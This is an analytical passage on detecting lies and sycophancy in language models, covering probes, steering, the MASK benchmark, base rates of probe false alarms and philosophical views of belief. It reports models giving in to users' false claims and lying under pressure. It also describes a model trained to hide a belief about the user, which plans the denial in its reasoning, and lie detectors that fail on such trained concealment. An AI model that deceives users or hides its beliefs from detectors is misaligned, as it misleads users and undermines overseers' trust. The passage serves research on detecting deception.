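In Gemma, a probe trained only on opinions was good at detecting when the model gave in to the user about a fact. It can't have learned to detect false claims, because those opinions were neither true nor false in the relevant way. It probably detected capitulation. Anyone who took its output as a sign that Gemma knew the user was wrong would have misidentified the representation.

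The two signals were more separate in Llama, so its probe for facts might respond partly to falsity. But the researchers warn that small differences between the datasets may remain. They also read the activations after the model had written its reply, when a probe can pick up what the model has just said. Such a signal can't show what the model believed before it answered.

Steering gave the same contrast between the models. The direction for giving in on facts and the direction for giving in on opinions had a cosine of 0.84 in Gemma and −0.11 in Llama, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means a right angle. Researchers therefore have to check in each model whether a "sycophancy signal" carries any information about truth.

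### Flattered or persuaded

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) propose in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that a model that drops a correct answer may be revising it based on what it reads and giving the user's word too much weight. We have assumed so far that the model does this to please the user. If the proposal is right, much of what looks like lying is honest error.

One study tested two GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna, and two Claude models, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. It took multiple-choice exam questions that each model had answered correctly, added a statement supporting a plausible wrong option, and varied who made the statement. An apparently credible source, such as an expert or a reference work, changed the models' answers far more often than the user did. The models also followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better record of accuracy. When the user and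 a credible source backed different wrong options, models that changed their answers sided with the source more often than with the user.

If a model agrees with a user's false claim to please the user, it should stop agreeing when the user can't see its answer. The researchers told the models either that the user would read the answer and might respond, or that only an independent grader would see it. In both conditions, they said that only factual correctness would count. The user's false claim moved the answers by about the same amount in each. The researchers checked separately that the models understood who would see the answer and used that information when it mattered.

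This result makes "lie" a less fitting label. A model that still says "Sydney" to a private grader isn't saying it to win the user's approval. It may have come to believe the claim for the length of the conversation, which would be an honest error, or it may agree out of habit, whoever is listening, which would be a lapse. The user still has some special influence, though, since the models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party.

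A model can make an honest error by reasoning badly. Suppose it gives Canberra a 90% probability of being Australia's capital and Sydney 10%, and a user then says the capital is Sydney. Suppose also that users are four times as likely to say this if Sydney is the capital as they are if Canberra is. By Bayes' rule, the rule for updating beliefs on evidence, the odds for Canberra should fall from 9:1 to 9:4, which is still a probability of 69%. A model that switches to Sydney has made an honest error by giving the user's claim too much weight.

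Shapira and colleagues also looked inside two smaller open models. They found 1,000 weights, out of billions, that supported giving in to users, and set them to zero. The models gave in less, but they also became less willing to accept corrections from credible sources. When the researchers repeated the search using only examples with credible sources, about a third of the selected weights were the same, compared with 70% to 85% when they repeated the original search with new examples. So the two behaviors depend on some of the same weights, but not all.

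Their findings don't refute Pandey's, because they tested large commercial models on exam questions and Pandey tested open models on trivia. A truth signal could also survive in a model whose answers no longer follow it. The most useful experiment would combine the two methods by reading a validated truth signal in an open model while the model answers a private grader. If the model said "Sydney" and the signal still marked the claim as false, the model wouldn't simply have been persuaded.

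### Establishing belief by asking

Researchers can look for lies without a probe by comparing what a model says under pressure with what it says when asked neutrally, as Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) did in *The MASK Benchmark*. They define lying as making a statement that differs from the model's belief, with the intent that someone believe the statement. They call a model inaccurate when its belief is false. A model can therefore be inaccurate but honest, or accurate but dishonest.

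Each of their 1,500 examples concerns a checkable claim, such as the US poverty rate in 2020.

1. A pressure prompt gives the model a reason to say something false about the claim, for instance in a press statement or a grant proposal.
2. In separate prompts, the researchers ask about the claim neutrally three times. For yes/no claims they also ask two indirect questions.
3. Another language model works out which value of the claim each reply supports, and a program compares the values.

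If the neutral answers are inconsistent, the model counts as having no belief, so its statement under pressure doesn't count as a lie. Here the benchmark matches the traditional definition on speakers who have no opinion. Avoiding the question under pressure doesn't count as a lie either.

Among the ten models listed in the main results, the share of lies ran from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. These models all date from early 2025 or before, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs but weren't more honest. Ren and colleagues also asked GPT-4o, after its replies and outside the role it had been playing, whether it had told the truth. Its reports matched their labels in 84% of the cases they had classed as clearly honest or dishonest.

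This method suits dispositionalists and interpretationists because it relies on several answers instead of one. It also avoids having to decide what a probe tracks. However, Ren and colleagues build intent into the scenarios, by choosing ones in which the reply could plausibly mislead someone, and don't test for it. The method would also classify a model as honest if it concealed its view in the neutral questions too.

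The neutral questions also come from a different conversation, so the method assumes that pressure doesn't change the model's belief. This is why Ren and colleagues exclude prompts that offer new evidence. But Shapira and colleagues' results suggest that a user merely stating an opinion can also work as evidence. If so, a sycophantic reply that differs from the neutral answer might be an error that the user caused. The definition in *Did you lie?* is stricter because it requires the model to know that it is lying in the same context in which it lies.

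The same researchers built models that come much closer to meeting that requirement. They trained one to hold a hidden belief that the user is a woman. When the user asked it to translate a first-person story into French, it noted in its written reasoning that she was female and chose feminine word forms. When she asked whether it thought she was male or female, it wrote in its reasoning that it knew and should deny it, then replied that it had no such information. The belief guides another task and is present in the same context as the denial, and the model states a plan to conceal it. All three views of belief support calling this a lie.

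*Did you lie?* describes a circularity problem with such clear cases. Showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a form of lie detection, so researchers can build test cases only from lies they know how to detect. Lies that leave no trace in the written reasoning may look different.

### How many conflicts would be lies

If lies are rare, even a good probe will produce many conflicts that aren't lies. Suppose, for illustration, that a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 10 are lies, 100 are honest errors, and 890 are correct and sincere. A truth probe flags any answer it classes as false.

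| Kind of answer | Number | Flagged by the probe | Share of all flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies | 10 | 9 | 12% |
| Honest errors | 100 | 20 | 27% |
| Correct answers | 890 | 44.5 (5%) | 61% |
| Total | 1,000 | 73.5 | 100% |

The probe detects nine out of ten lies and wrongly flags only one in twenty correct answers. Yet 61% of the answers it flags are true and sincere, and the probe misclassifies them as false. Another 27% are honest errors, which the probe correctly classifies as false without revealing what the model believes. Calling every flagged answer a lie would therefore be wrong 88% of the time.

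The share of flagged answers that are lies depends heavily on how common lies are. *Did you lie?* paired each question with one prompt that encouraged honesty and another that encouraged lying. If half of the 1,000 answers were lies and half were correct, the same probe would flag 450 lies and 25 correct answers, so 95% of its flags would be lies. A probe can do very well in such a test and still be a poor guide to ordinary conversations if lies are rarer there.

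Lowering the rate of false alarms helps more than catching the last few lies. An earlier study reported a probe that caught at least 96% of lies while flagging 1% of honest answers. *Did you lie?* found a discrepancy in the code that set the probe's threshold and measured 73% after correcting it. If 10 of 1,000 answers are lies and the probe flags 1% of the rest, it would flag about 17 answers at the corrected rate, about 7 of them lies. At the uncorrected rate, it would flag about 20, about 10 of them lies. In both cases, roughly half of the flags or more would be false alarms.

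The rates in the invented example may also be too favorable. The same researchers tested four detectors on models they had prompted to lie and on 13 models they had trained to hide something. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of other answers passed, so guessing scores 0.5. With prompted lies, the median scores were between 0.81 and 0.85. With trained lies, two older detectors fell to 0.52 and 0.50, and a new probe fell to 0.65. A language model that read the written reasoning still scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had chosen models whose reasoning stated the hidden belief.

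Combining a probe with neutral questioning could do better than either alone. In the invented example, suppose researchers ask the model again about the claim in each flagged answer, neutrally and in several ways. The model contradicts its original answer for all nine lies, but for only two of the errors and two of the correct answers. Lies then make up nine of the 13 remaining conflicts, or 69% instead of 12%. This works only if the two methods tend to fail on different answers. If odd wording causes both to fail, the second check adds much less.

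### Which label each view supports

Belief is an inner state with a certain role on one view, a pattern of tendencies on another, and part of the best rational explanation of behavior on the third. The table below lists the labels these views support for the test cases, and its last column gives the experiment that would do most to change each label.

| Case | Representationalism | Dispositionalism | Interpretationism | Test that could change the label |
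|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sting | No label yet. An honest error if the signal guides nothing, or a lapse if it guides the model's other answers about him. | No label yet. An honest error if the model treats him as a police officer in most tasks, or a lapse if it does so only here. | Not a lie, because no goal explains one. An honest error or a lapse, depending on its other answers. | Ask about his work in other ways, then reverse the signal and ask again |
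| Pressured agreement | A possible lie if the signal behind the plain answer still marks "Sydney" as false. An honest error if that signal has reversed. | Insincere, and a possible lie, if the model still relies on Canberra elsewhere in the conversation. In between if its behavior is mixed. | A lie if a wish to please explains its behavior best. An honest error if it acts on "Sydney" when nobody would be pleased. | Give the model a private task that depends on the capital, and read the signal while it works |
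| Unused signal | Misidentified representation, because the signal doesn't play a belief's role | Misidentified representation, because the signal underlies no tendency | Misidentified representation, because the signal explains no behavior | Look for other copies of the same information, and alter them together |

The views agree completely about the unused signal. They also agree that the Sting case, as it stands, isn't a lie. Even if the probe has found the model's belief, nothing suggests that the model intended to mislead anyone. The answer could be a lie only if lying requires no intention to deceive, and even then only if the "yes" was an assertion rather than a slip.

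Before running any of these experiments, researchers should check that the probe is worth testing. A probe that fails on negated sentences would count as a misidentified representation on any view.

When a model agrees with a user under pressure, the views can reach different verdicts on the same evidence. Suppose the model tells both the user and a private grader that Australia's capital is Sydney, and privately books a flight there to visit the parliament. Suppose also that the signal that guides its plain answers still marks the claim as false. A dispositionalist would say that for now the model believes, or mostly believes, the claim, so its answer is an honest error. An interpretationist would probably agree, since a wish to please can't explain a private booking.

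The case is harder for a representationalist, who must decide whether the model still has the belief. If the signal no longer guides anything in this conversation, it may not be playing a belief's role, and the verdict would match the others. If the model still has the belief but something is blocking it, the answer goes against what the model believes. It still wouldn't be a lie on the traditional definition, because a model that misleads itself as much as its user has no plan to deceive her. If removing whatever blocks the signal made the model immediately correct both its answer and its booking, the belief was probably there all along.
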